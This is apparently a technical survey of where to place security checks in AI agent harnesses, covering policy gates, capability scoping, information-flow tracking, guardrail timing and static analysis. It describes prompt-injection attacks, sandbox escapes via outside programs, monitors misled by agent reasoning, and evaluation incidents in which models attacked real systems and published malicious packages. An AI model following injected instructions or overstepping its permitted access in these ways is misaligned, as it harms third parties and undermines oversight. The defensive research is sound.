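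Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a fixed tool call that replaced a merchant's payout account with an attacker's. LangChain's normal code ran it against a mock payment system. A gate called ScopeGate, placed between the model and the tools, denied the identical call. ScopeGate uses no language model and works in five stages:

1. **Scope.** Deny the call if the operator's policy does not list the tool.
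2. **Authorization.** Deny it if a restricted argument, such as the payee's account, is not on the list of permitted values.
3. **Money ceiling.** Deny a payment unless the amount is a finite number between zero and the limit.
4. **Idempotency.** Where the policy requires it, deny an action that lacks a trusted identifier. The identifier lets the system recognise a repeated request, so that one refund does not become ten.
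5. **Default deny.** Allow the call only if it has passed every stage, and treat any error as a denial.

The policy has to come from the operator, and no model output may enter it. Otherwise, text that corrupts a tool call could corrupt the policy too.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. Preparing them exposed a mistake in an earlier prototype, which denied a payment only if the amount was greater than the limit. When the amount was the special value "not a number", the prototype allowed the payment, because any greater-than or less-than comparison with that value is false. The current version follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of safe defaults and allows a payment only if it confirms that the amount is in range.

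In another test, a model received ScopeGate's reasons for each denial and tried for 40 rounds to bypass it. The model made 29 unauthorised attempts, and ScopeGate denied them all. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, attempted a fraudulent payout in all 10 trials, and ScopeGate stopped each one. In a separate control test, ScopeGate allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

These are small tests, and the payout case suits the design because the policy listed only one legitimate account. In the refund example, ScopeGate would deny the call if the policy named only customer A. But a support desk's policy would have to list every customer, so the refund of 400 to B would go through under a ceiling of 500. ScopeGate compares calls with what the operator permits in general, which limits how much a confused agent can do but does not establish what the user asked for.

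A better model reduces the need for the gate but doesn't remove it. In a related test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials on average, while the 15 flagship models did so in 18.9%.

*ToolFence* (2026) ties permissions more closely to the task. It compiles a blueprint of permitted actions before the agent starts. If the agent later needs an action outside the blueprint, a judge model can grant it after reading the user's request and a description of where each argument must come from. The judge does not receive the argument values, so an attacker cannot use them to send it instructions. Ordinary code still checks each granted call against the required origins, the current stage of the work and the remaining budget.

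### Giving each agent less authority

Coding agents have a similar problem with files and commands. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to fix failing tests. The main agent delegates running the tests to one sub-agent, the runner, and editing the code to another, the patcher. An attacker has planted a message in the test output saying that a signing key has changed and asking for an edit to a source file. The edit would let the attacker forge logins, but a single policy for the whole task has to permit it, because it looks ordinary and the task requires editing source files.

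The CapScope system fixes permissions before any agent has read the project's files. A model receives only the developer's request and the file names, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code then turns the prediction into a limit that later text cannot raise. Each permission is a pair (e, φ), where e is a type of effect (read, write or execute) and φ is a test on the arguments, such as "the path is inside the source folder". The harness runs a call only if the agent that made it holds a pair whose e matches the call's effect and whose φ accepts its arguments. A sub-agent can receive (e, φ′) only if φ accepts everything that φ′ accepts. The runner gets no permission to write, so the planted edit fails.

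Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements on five small Python repairs, with instructions planted in five kinds of text.

| Permissions | Planted action ran | Repair succeeded | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of forbidden operations | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
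| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list was almost useless because the planted actions were ones a developer might want in other situations. Under CapScope the model still proposed the planted action in 34 of 75 runs, so most of the protection came from the harness. The extra time came partly from agents repeating requests that CapScope had refused. Five runs hit the 15-minute limit, which raised the mean, and the median was 208 seconds. In two of the seven failed repairs, the prediction had left out a permission the patcher needed.

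All three successful attacks came through a project instruction file that the harness loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues trace such failures to two causes. Some grants were wider than the subtask needed, and injected text influenced how the main agent described a subtask, which affected the permissions the sub-agent received. Within a single agent, authority is still ambient, meaning that the model names a file and the harness looks for any permission that covers it. The experiment used one inexpensive model, qwen3.5-flash, so the attack rates may not carry over to stronger models.

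### Carrying the origin of each value

CapScope cannot tell where the arguments of a permitted call came from. Information-flow designs attach a record of origin to each value, so a check can use it at the moment of the call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that unsafe behaviour "can arise from influence, not content alone". For example, whether an amount of 400 is safe depends on who chose it.

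Label tracking has the problem mentioned earlier, that before long every piece of data carries every label. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, avoids this by dividing the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes the arrangement:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the task.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text when the program needs something from it and returns a value.
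3. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and tags each value with its origin.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the tagged arguments.

Suppose the support worker now asks the agent to refund A "the amount in the attached complaint". The plan takes the payee from the worker and the amount from the quarantined model. The complaint can't change the payee or add a second refund, because the planning model never reads it, but it can still set the amount to 400. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that separating the models does not by itself protect the data, which is why CaMeL also needs the tags and policies. If a policy required refund amounts to come from the worker or the order database, the interpreter would block the call.

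FIDES, another 2025 design, gives each value an integrity label, which records whether its source is trustworthy, and a confidentiality label, which records who may learn the value. The integrity label would stop the inflated refund, and the confidentiality label would stop the agent from emailing A's address to B.

People often want an agent to act on a stranger's data, and a strict policy blocks this too. To pay an invoice, for example, the agent has to take the amount and account number from a document that someone else wrote. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility on the banking tasks in AgentDojo.

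Garby and colleagues also describe two leaks in CaMeL. In the first, a program sets a value to "yes" and changes it to "no" only in some cases, depending on a secret. When the program skips the change, CaMeL has no operation to label, so it still treats the value as public, even though the "yes" reveals the secret. Schneider's limit applies here too, because the monitor observes only the run that took place.

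The other leak is in the code around the interpreter. When a policy blocks an attempt, an outer loop that CaMeL does not track tries again. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. Error messages can also leak. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves, for a tagged two-model agent, that letting an attacker see refused calls and their arguments can disclose private data, but showing only the name of the refused tool discloses nothing.

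FIDES has deliberate gaps. It does not track secrets through decisions that depend on them, and it can optionally let through values with few possibilities, such as yes or no. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer of a particular run cannot tell an intended exception from a leak.

LLMbda is a small programming language in which every operation passes on the labels of its inputs. To treat untrusted data as trusted, a programmer has to write an explicit step that a reviewer can find. A computer-checked proof shows that untrusted or secret inputs cannot influence results that should be independent of them, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The interpreter covered by the proof is also the harness that calls the model, so less of the surrounding code is untracked.

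An agent written in LLMbda, with enforcement always on, completed about as many of the banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. The LLMbda agent resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. This suggests that a sound design need not lose half its usefulness, though the evidence covers only banking tasks.

Tracking where each argument came from does not settle how much influence untrusted text should have over a tool call. If the worker says "refund A 40 if the complaint mentions damage", every argument comes from the worker, but whoever wrote the complaint controls whether the refund happens. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, calls this branch steering and permits it. The worker delegated that decision, so blocking it would defeat the request. For a large payment, the harness could prompt the worker to confirm whenever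 the branch depends on untrusted text.

The method also needs tools with meaningful arguments. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* leaves out the policies on tagged values. It instead restricts how the agent can call the quarantined model and adds redundant checks there.

### The second deputy

All these designs examine the agent's own calls, but a sandboxed coding agent also writes files that other programs on the developer's machine read. Code editors, their extensions and Git tools often run outside the sandbox with the developer's full permissions, and some start programs specified in project files.

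A stranger's text can therefore pass through two deputies. It first leads the agent to write a file inside the project, which the sandbox permits. A trusted program outside the sandbox later reads the file and acts on it, so the stranger's instruction runs with the developer's authority even though the sandbox worked as intended.

The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* (2026) reports seven flaws that Pillar Security found in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. The flaws involved project settings that worked as code, incomplete lists of forbidden operations, commands that a harness allowed by name without checking their arguments, and privileged background services that the agent could reach from inside the sandbox. Cursor's developers fixed one flaw in version 3.0.0, and OpenAI fixed one in Codex. Google left two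 in Antigravity unpatched because it judged them hard to exploit. Pillar's researchers answer that an attack only requires a developer to trust a poisoned project, which is an everyday risk with these tools.

The best place for a check is where the second program uses the file, because that is when the harm occurs. The program should treat any file the agent has written as untrusted, and run nothing from it without a new decision. Christodorescu and colleagues point to web browsers as a model. Browsers restrict what a third-party script can do, and can refuse a script that has changed since the site's developer approved it. An editor could likewise run project-defined programs inside the agent's sandbox, or start them outside only if their hashes match an approved version. A background service needs to check who is making a request, or the sandbox should block access to it.

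A harness controls what leaves the sandbox, even though it cannot rewrite every editor extension. It can forbid the agent to write files known to start programs, but any list of such files will have gaps because it depends on what the developer has installed. A safer default is to have the agent work in a separate copy of the project that no outside program opens, and to move changes to the real folder only after review. The harness should flag any change to a settings file or script and record that the agent wrote it, so the developer does not mistake it for a colleague's work.

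## What can a check at each point see and stop?

An agent can leak a secret without any attacker. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and then to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains a private access key. One tool copies the file, another uploads the project, and the key leaks. The researchers observed this with Claude Haiku 4.5.

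Both requests are legitimate, and the agent uses only the user's own authority. Whether a check can prevent the leak depends on its position in the pipeline, which determines what information it receives and which effects have not yet happened.

### Ten positions compared

| Position | What it can see | What it can still prevent | What misses it | Can it judge meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration loader | Settings, hooks and tool-server definitions | Programs that those settings would start | Everything the agent does later | No, it compares names, values and hashes |
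| Input guardrail | The user's request | Anything the model would start, if the guardrail finishes first | Startup programs, and instructions in files or web pages | Yes |
| The model | The whole prompt | Tool calls it declines to write | Startup programs and template commands | Yes, but text in the prompt can mislead it |
| Output guardrail | The final answer | Delivery of that answer | Tool calls that have already run | Yes |
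| Hook before a tool call | The tool's name and arguments | That call | Startup programs, template commands and provider-run tools | Only if it consults a model or a person |
| The tool's own code | The actual files or records | That tool's effects | Every other tool | Only through rules written for that tool |
| Operating-system sandbox | Files, processes and connections | Access beyond its limits | Programs outside the sandbox, and misuse of permitted access | No |
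| Network boundary | Destinations, and sometimes content | Connections to forbidden addresses | Local damage, and misuse of permitted addresses | No |
| Remote service | The account, the request and its own records | Changes to those records | Everything that happens elsewhere | Only through its own rules |
| Review afterwards | The log of actions and results | Further harm | Whatever the log leaves out | Yes, often with the most evidence |

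The configuration loader is the first point where a check can stop a project's own programs from starting. A check there cannot help with the access key, because nothing in the project's settings is wrong. An input guardrail would also pass both requests, since neither mentions a key.

The model has the user's task in its context, so it is well placed to infer that a configuration file may hold secrets. But it can copy a file without reading it. An output guardrail could stop the agent from printing the key in its final answer, but it checks that answer only after the project has been uploaded to GitHub.

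A hook can act before the upload, but it receives the folder's name, so it can detect the key only if its developer wrote it to open and search the files. The publishing tool can do the same search more easily because it already handles the files, but only if its developer included the search. Users also have to trust that the tool works as described. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool described as writing a file, whose code also sends the size of the text to a metrics service.

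An operating-system sandbox covers any program inside it, including one that a script starts and that never appears in the model's context. But the agent in the example needs access to both projects and to the internet, so the sandbox has to allow everything the leak requires. A network boundary, such as a firewall outside the agent's machine, would stop the key from going to an unknown server but would allow an upload to GitHub. It often can't inspect the upload because the content is encrypted.

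GitHub could refuse an upload that contains something in the format of a key, but it can't know which files the user meant to publish. A reviewer who reads the log afterwards can connect the copying with the upload and tell the user to cancel the key, which limits the damage if nobody has used it yet.

Checks near the model have more information about the purpose of an action but miss effects that begin elsewhere. Checks near the resource cover more of the paths to it but have less information about why the agent is using it. A designer can narrow this information gap by passing the purpose down to the check near the resource.

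Adam and colleagues propose doing this inside tools. The developer wraps each operation that has an outside effect, such as writing a file, in its own sandbox. The harness sends a policy with every call, for example "write only to this project's folder", and the sandbox applies it once the real file path is known. A sandbox around the whole tool server could not do this, because one server may handle several requests with different policies at once. An automated analysis of the tool's code checks that the developer has wrapped every such operation. The researchers tried a prototype on one real tool server, and it found effects that no sandbox covered. For a server on someone else's machine, the harness would also need proof that the server is running the code the analysis examined.

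### Guardrails that run alongside the agent

Even a well-placed guardrail can finish too late to prevent an action. OpenAI's guide *Guardrails* describes two ways to run an input guardrail in the JavaScript version of the Agents SDK, the company's library for building agents. In parallel mode, the default, the guardrail and the agent start together. If the guardrail finds a problem, the SDK raises an error and halts the run, but the agent may already have used some tools. In blocking mode, the SDK calls the model only after the guardrail has finished.

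Suppose the guardrail takes 800 milliseconds to return a verdict, the model takes 600 to write its first tool call, and the call takes 50 to run. The table also includes a third arrangement, in which the model starts at once but the harness holds its tool call until the verdict arrives.

| Arrangement | Model starts | Tool call runs | Verdict arrives | Delay for a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
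| Parallel | 0 ms | 600–650 ms | 800 ms | None |
| Hold the tool call | 0 ms | 800–850 ms | 800 ms | 200 ms |
| Hold the model too (blocking) | 800 ms | 1,400–1,450 ms | 800 ms | 800 ms |

In parallel mode, the tool call finishes 150 milliseconds before the check returns its verdict, so if the call sent an email, halting the run would not undo it.

Let g be the time the guardrail takes and m the time the model takes to produce its first tool call. In parallel mode, the call's effect begins before the guardrail's verdict whenever m < g. Holding the call until the verdict adds a delay of max(0, g − m), and holding the model adds g. If the model takes two seconds to produce its first call and the guardrail takes 800 milliseconds, holding the call adds no delay. Parallel mode would also be safe in that run, unless a busy server delayed the guardrail by more than 1.2 seconds.

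Holding the call is therefore the better choice when a guardrail's purpose is to prevent side effects. OpenAI's guide offers only parallel and blocking modes, but a developer could hold calls by adding a check to each tool that waits for the guardrail's result. Blocking mode still avoids paying for a model call that the guardrail would reject, and it keeps the model from using tools that the harness cannot hold before the guardrail finishes.

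The SDK's guardrails also differ in coverage. An input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain, and an output guardrail runs only for the agent that gives the final answer. Tool guardrails run before and after a tool call, but only for function tools, which developers write themselves. They do not apply to tools on OpenAI's servers or to the SDK's built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer and editing files. According to a more recent edition of OpenAI's guide, they also do not apply to handoffs, in which one agent passes the task to another.

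So a developer who has put a guardrail on every function tool may still have left the shell unguarded. The SDK has a separate approval setting for a local shell. When a call needs approval, the SDK records the request, pauses the run and returns its state to the application, which can resume the run after a person decides. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends putting validation "next to the tool that creates the side effect". For authorised security testing, it tells developers to compare the exact target, action and caller with a written scope, and to block the action if the reviewer is unavailable. Applications built with the SDK do not come with Codex's automatic reviewer, so their developers have to add one.

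### Tools that run on the provider's servers

A local hook can't stop a call to a tool that runs elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, Anthropic's servers run four of the tools that developers can give Claude: web search, web fetching, code execution and tool search. Once a developer enables them in a request, the servers run the loop, so the model may search, read the results and search again before the application receives any response. The calls listed in that response have usually already finished.

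Anthropic's servers return control early in two main cases. If the loop reaches its repetition limit, it pauses, and the application can decide whether to continue. If the model requests a server tool and one of the application's own tools together, the server tool waits until the application returns the result of its own tool. A developer can't use either case as a safety check, because most server calls finish without either occurring.

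OpenAI has a similar division. OpenAI's *Tools* lists web search, file search and a code interpreter among the tools that run on its servers. The shell tool can run there or locally. Developers can give a local shell an approval function. A shell in OpenAI's container doesn't accept one, but developers can restrict which network addresses the container may contact. Remote MCP servers are an exception, because OpenAI's API can require approval before it calls their tools.

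The user's sandbox and firewall miss provider-run tools as well. Suppose hidden text on a web page leads the model to fetch a URL containing a customer's name. The provider's server makes the request, and that site's owner can read the name. The user's machine has connected only to the model provider.

The developer has to act before sending the request, by leaving out a tool, limiting the websites a tool may use, or keeping secrets out of the prompt. If a task requires approval for each web request, the developer should replace the provider's tool with one that the local harness runs.

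### Combining several positions

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, put checks at four points in the agent's loop and connect them, so that a warning at one point tightens the others. A tool call passes through the system as follows:

1. **Filter the context.** Before the model reads any outside text, a filter removes hidden characters and comments, looks for injected instructions and labels the text with its source. It treats tool results the same way.
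2. **Check privileges.** When the model writes a tool call, ordinary code checks that the agent still has permission to use the tool and that nobody has altered the tool's description.
3. **Review the action.** A set of rules gives the call a risk score. Low-risk calls proceed, high-risk calls stop, and a separate model judges those in between.
4. **Recover.** If the reviewing model diagnoses an attack, the harness restores a recent snapshot of the files and the agent's memory. It then takes away the most destructive tools, and returns them after a run of safe actions.

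The privilege check comes before the review because it takes little compute and the model then doesn't have to judge calls the agent isn't allowed to make. If more than 30% of the last 20 actions broke a rule, the harness sends every later call to the reviewing model, including those with low scores.

In the main tests with a single agent running DeepSeek-Chat, attacks succeeded 49.2% of the time without a defence. An external guardrail reduced this to 45.0%, a safety policy in the prompt to 38.7%, and SafeHarness to 26.4%. Task completion stayed between 94% and 96%. In tests where a second agent criticised the first one's actions, completion fell from 86.5% without a defence to 77.9% with SafeHarness. Lin and colleagues attribute this drop to blocked unsafe actions.

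These results support combining checks at different positions, but they don't isolate the effect of placement, since SafeHarness also has privileges and rollback that the other defences lack. The tests also used simulated tools. Lin and colleagues' claim that their four layers leave no stage of execution unprotected holds only for the loop they describe, which begins when the harness builds the context. A project's hook or tool server that starts earlier would not pass through any of the four layers.

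#### Different checks for different agents

Lin and colleagues designed one set of layers by hand. Li, Ma and colleagues argue in *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) that the right checks depend on the model and the work it does. Their system automatically searches for a harness H = (P, C) to suit each combination. P is a written policy for how the models should judge trust, purpose and permission. C is code that determines which checks run, when, and with what information, and whether a tool call goes ahead.

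An automated designer proposes a harness, tests it on harmless and harmful tasks, studies the failures and tries again. The system measures usefulness separately because a harness that refused everything would look perfectly safe. A reviewer without access to the test tasks rejects rules that depend on superficial details, such as a particular file name.

The resulting harnesses differed by model and by type of work. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a light policy and two checks on meaning were enough to stop every attack in one set of held-out tests. GLM-5, a less safe model, needed more fixed gates and a record of where information came from. For file work, the code checked what a command did and which paths it touched. For finance, it distinguished trades from payments out of the account and kept a transaction history, because trades that are acceptable one at a time can add up to market manipulation.

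The kind of harm also determines whether a check should audit text or actions. In one benchmark, an agent can cause harm by repeating dangerous content in its answer. A gate on tool calls never receives that content, so the harness has to examine the text. In the telecom tasks, harmful actions used ordinary customer-service tools, and two fixed defences, CaMeL and DRIFT, did not reduce those attacks at all.

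Across 15 combinations of model and domain, the generated harnesses cut the success rate of attacks made through the user's own request from 50.9% to 12.6%, and of attacks hidden in other material from 40.4% to 7.4%. The agents' usefulness fell from 83.1% to 79.8%. Progent, the rule-based system mentioned earlier, gave similar protection but reduced usefulness to 56.4%. But every deployment of the generated harnesses gets its own machine-written enforcement code, and by Anderson's standard, somebody has to verify each version before relying on it.

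#### Guardian models for skills

A check can also act on a skill before the agent reads it. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests two arrangements in which a second model, the guardian, removes suspicious instructions. A static guardian rewrites the skill files before the session, while a dynamic guardian filters their text during the session, each time the agent asks for it.

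The tests used 139 combinations of a task and a malicious instruction. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code and no defence, attacks succeeded in 36.0% of them. A general security policy in the system prompt reduced this to 26.6%. Even a warning that named the exact attack, which a real defender could not write, only reduced it to 23.0%. The dynamic guardian reduced the rate to 12.9% and the static one to 7.2%, and the agent completed slightly more of its tasks with either. Both guardians also worked with two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Nemotron, but task success with those models fell by four to seven percentage points.

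The order changed when the researchers disguised the same instructions, for instance by translating them or presenting them as a required configuration step. Among 43 combinations that were especially vulnerable to this, at least one version of the attack succeeded in 81.4% without a guardian, 39.5% with the static guardian and 18.6% with the dynamic one. The dynamic guardian did worst when the agent requested a skill's complete documentation at once, which made it easier for a hidden instruction to get through.

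Neither guardian knew what the user had asked for, so neither could judge whether an instruction suited the task. Rewriting also lost information. The static guardian merged 150 supporting files into the main skill files, and a skill for making presentations lost about half its content. The tests covered only instructions that the agent had to choose to follow. A static guardian acts early enough to also remove template commands, but a dynamic guardian would act too late if the harness ran those commands before passing the text to the guardian.

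### A prompt that took the place of a network boundary

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that a statement to the model can fail badly as a safeguard. It was testing Claude models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find a piece of secret text. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment, which an outside company had built, to the real internet.

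In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, the company describes four incidents in which models broke into real systems:

- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public repository. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it.
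- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one organisation's systems. It stopped when it realised that they were real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command for doing so did not work, and the model went on to attack a third party.

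The statement about the internet was only text in the prompt, and nothing enforced it when the tool calls ran. It may have made matters worse by giving a model that believed it a reason to treat real systems as fake. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. Either way, a closed network would have blocked the connections, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

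The wording of notices and instructions still matters. Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident from intermediate points and changed the evidence. The model took some action against the real company in about 69% of unchanged replays and about 67% of those that added a record showing the business had existed for years. The rate fell to about 23% when the company's system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero with a firm note from the operator. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". But Mythos 5 mostly carried on when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

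Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have detected these actions. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The research model's attack looked much like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier's instructions allowed.

A separate monitor that reviews records afterwards flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the records, the figure rose to about 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Information from the agent being checked can therefore make a check less reliable.

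A network boundary can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic now asks testers to block the internet by default, confirm before every evaluation that the block works, and monitor the model as it acts. In Anthropic's own tests, a new classifier blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs, ends the task, and alerts a person.

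### Placing checks for one agent

Suppose Priya asks an agent to read a contractor's repository and email a summary to her manager, Tom. The agent needs to read files and send one message. It doesn't need to run the contractor's code. Her harness could arrange the work as follows:

1. **Isolate the repository.** A small program downloads the files into a disposable container that holds no passwords, then closes the container's network connection. If the files arrive in an archive, the program uses an extractor with a size limit.
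2. **Start elsewhere.** The harness starts in its own empty folder outside the container. It never opens the repository as a project, so it does not load the contractor's settings, hooks, skills or tool servers.
3. **Limit the tools.** The model gets one tool for reading files inside the container and another for submitting a draft. It has no shell and no provider-run tools.
4. **Fix the recipient.** The harness records Tom's address from Priya's request before the model reads any file.
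5. **Prepare the draft.** The harness converts the summary to plain text, removes web links and searches it for passwords and keys. Plain text matters because a formatted email can load an image from an outside address when Tom opens it, and that address could contain stolen data.
6. **Ask Priya.** The harness saves the finished text and shows her exactly that text with the recipient's address.
7. **Send it once.** If Priya approves, the harness sends the saved copy, using an email key that the model never receives. If she does not answer, it sends nothing.

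Three effects could cause harm here. The table tests each against the six conditions.

| Condition | The contractor's code runs | Data leaves over the network | The email goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Holds: the harness refuses project code from the start | Holds: the container's connection closes before the model reads a file | Holds: sending waits for Priya's approval |
| Coverage | Holds: the container confines any program that starts by accident | Holds: the harness may contact only the model provider and the email service | Holds: only the harness has the email key |
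| Binding | Holds: there is no approval that a later change could misuse | Holds: the harness connects to the same addresses that the rule permits | Holds: the harness sends the saved text that Priya read |
| Authority | Holds: the contractor's files cannot grant permissions | Holds: text in the repository cannot add an address | Holds: the recipient comes from Priya's request |
| Tamper resistance | Holds: programs in the container cannot change the harness | Holds: the network rules are outside the container | Holds: the model cannot edit the recipient or the approval |
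| Information | Holds: a complete ban needs no judgment about the code | Holds: the rule needs only the destination | **Holds only in part:** Priya can read the text but may not know whether it is true |

The first two effects are easy to control because the task doesn't require them. The harness can block all project code from running without having to identify which code is hostile. A coding agent that had to run the contractor's tests couldn't block all of it, and would depend much more on the container. Priya has to accept that the harness sends the contractor's files to the model provider, since the model can't read them otherwise.

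The email is harder, because the harness has to allow it. A hidden instruction in the repository could lead the model to describe dangerous code as safe. The summary would contain no password and go to the right person, so Priya would probably approve it. If the harness required the model to name the file behind each important statement, she or Tom could check those statements against the repository before relying on them. That would expose a false description of a file they opened, but not a dangerous file that the summary left out.

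## How are checks tested, and how much difference does their placement make?

Priya's agent is designed to send no email until she approves it. A programmer could still build the harness incorrectly, or add a second way to send email in a later release that bypasses her approval. Testers can look for such faults by recording what the harness does as it runs, or by analysing its code for paths that skip a check. Researchers have also attacked whole agents and counted how often the attacks succeed, but that count doesn't show whether every path includes the check.

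### Testing the order of events

An ordering test applies the mediation formula to a recorded session:

1. **Record the effects.** Log every process start, file write and network request, with the time it begins. The recorder should sit outside the harness, ideally in the operating system's kernel, because a harness's own log can omit actions its developers overlooked.
2. **Record the decisions.** Log each check's answer, the time it finished, and the party, action and content it covered.
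3. **Match them.** For each effect, search for an earlier approval of the same action and content for the same party.
4. **Report the rest.** Any effect without an earlier match is a violation.

Both logs need the same clock, since a small difference between two clocks could reverse the order of close events. In this short example, every event serves the same user's request:

| Time | Recorded by | Event |
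|---|---|---|
| 0.20 s | Check | Allows Git to start |
| 0.21 s | Kernel | Git starts |
| 3.10 s | Check | Allows the test program to start |
| 3.12 s | Kernel | The test program starts |
| 3.60 s | Kernel | The harness sends request R to a package site |
| 3.75 s | Check | Allows request R to the package site |
| 4.00 s | Check | Allows version B of `notes.txt` |
| 4.02 s | Kernel | The harness writes version B of `notes.txt` |

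The violation is the network request at 3.60 seconds, because its approval came 0.15 seconds later. A test that only checked whether each effect had an approval somewhere in the log would have missed it. If the harness had written a different version of `notes.txt` at 4.02 seconds, the search would have reported that too, as a binding failure.

The recorder has to cover every route an effect can take. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a test system whose sandbox has no network connection. When a guard approves a network request, the harness sends it from outside the sandbox. A recorder inside the sandbox would miss that request, so the study uses an independent observer that covers both routes.

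A recording also doesn't cover features that the session never used. To test startup, a developer could put a harmless marker program everywhere in a project that the harness might run one, then decline the trust dialog and check whether any of them ran. Skills, tool servers and resumed sessions each need a similar test.

### Finding missing checks in the code

Analysing the code can reveal a missing check on a path that nobody has run. The best-known example comes from Linux Security Modules (LSM), a framework that lets administrators choose the Linux kernel's access rules. Its developers inserted hooks by hand throughout the kernel. At each hook, the kernel calls the chosen security module and continues only if the module permits the operation.

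Hooks inside the kernel can examine the same object that the kernel then uses, which avoids the race that Watson later exploited in system call wrappers. But these hooks are scattered through a very large program, and a developer can easily forget one.

Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, turned the search for missing hooks into a problem for a type checker, a program that verifies that each function receives the kind of data it expects. Their method works roughly like this:

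1. Label each file or other protected object "unchecked" when a function first obtains it.
2. Mark every function that operates on such an object as requiring a "checked" one.
3. Change an object's label to "checked" only after a hook has approved it.
4. Follow all the chains of function calls, and report an error wherever an unchecked object reaches a function that requires a checked one.

Suppose function A obtains a file, calls a hook and passes the file to function B, which changes it. The type checker accepts this. If function C passes a file to B without calling a hook, the type checker reports an error, even if no user has ever triggered C.

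The researchers analysed four parts of the Linux kernel and got 524 errors, most of them false alarms. Many came from functions that only counted how many programs were using an object or prepared it for use. After the researchers marked those functions as safe, 126 errors remained.

One error was a real vulnerability in file locking. The kernel used a file descriptor to find a file, called the hook, and then used the descriptor to find the file again before locking it. If a program made its descriptor refer to a different file between the two lookups, the kernel locked a file the hook had never examined. LSM's developers fixed the flaw. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary test programs would not have revealed it, because they don't normally switch files at that moment.

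The analysis also found that a program that has mapped a file into its memory can keep reading the file after permissions change. A hook checks every ordinary read request. LSM's developers decided that this repeated check was optional and documented the difference.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that they could verify complete mediation for the kernel's key data structures, but their method had gaps. It did not cover global variables, which held fewer than 2% of the protected objects. It could also treat an unchecked object as checked if the code took it from inside a larger structure. The basic version established only that some hook ran before the operation, not that the hook checked the right permission.

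Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002), in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, modified the Linux kernel to log its sensitive operations and the authorization hooks that ran, so that they could find out which permissions each operation needed. They assumed that most hooks were in the right place, so an inconsistency probably indicated a mistake. For example, two commands used the same field of a file's record, but one went through two permission checks and the other only one. The method found three misplaced or missing hooks in the file system, and developers have since fixed them. Logging one system call in 20 slowed a benchmark by about 11%.

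A later change to the code can undo this work. Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards (2002) warn in *Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework* that a kernel modification may accidentally open a security hole, and they offer their tools for repeated use. Harness developers have the same problem. Anthropic removed Claude Code's early request for Git's status, but it reappeared seven months later.

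### Has anyone done this for an agent harness?

No published study appears to have verified the placement of checks throughout an agent harness the way Zhang and colleagues did for parts of Linux, though several have done part of this work. Adam and colleagues, for example, analyze a tool's code for effects that no sandbox covers, but they don't analyze the harness that calls the tool.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a program that searches an agent's source code for functions with side effects and flags any direct call that bypasses the approval gate. It cannot follow calls that the agent selects while running, and it does not search other developers' libraries. Agents rely heavily on both, so the program mainly catches accidental bypasses in a developer's own code.

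The same study's stronger solution for network access is to run the agent in a private network whose only exit is the gate, so a developer doesn't have to find every network call in the code. The researchers tested this with five agent frameworks, and the kernel refused a connection from a tool that tried to bypass the gate.

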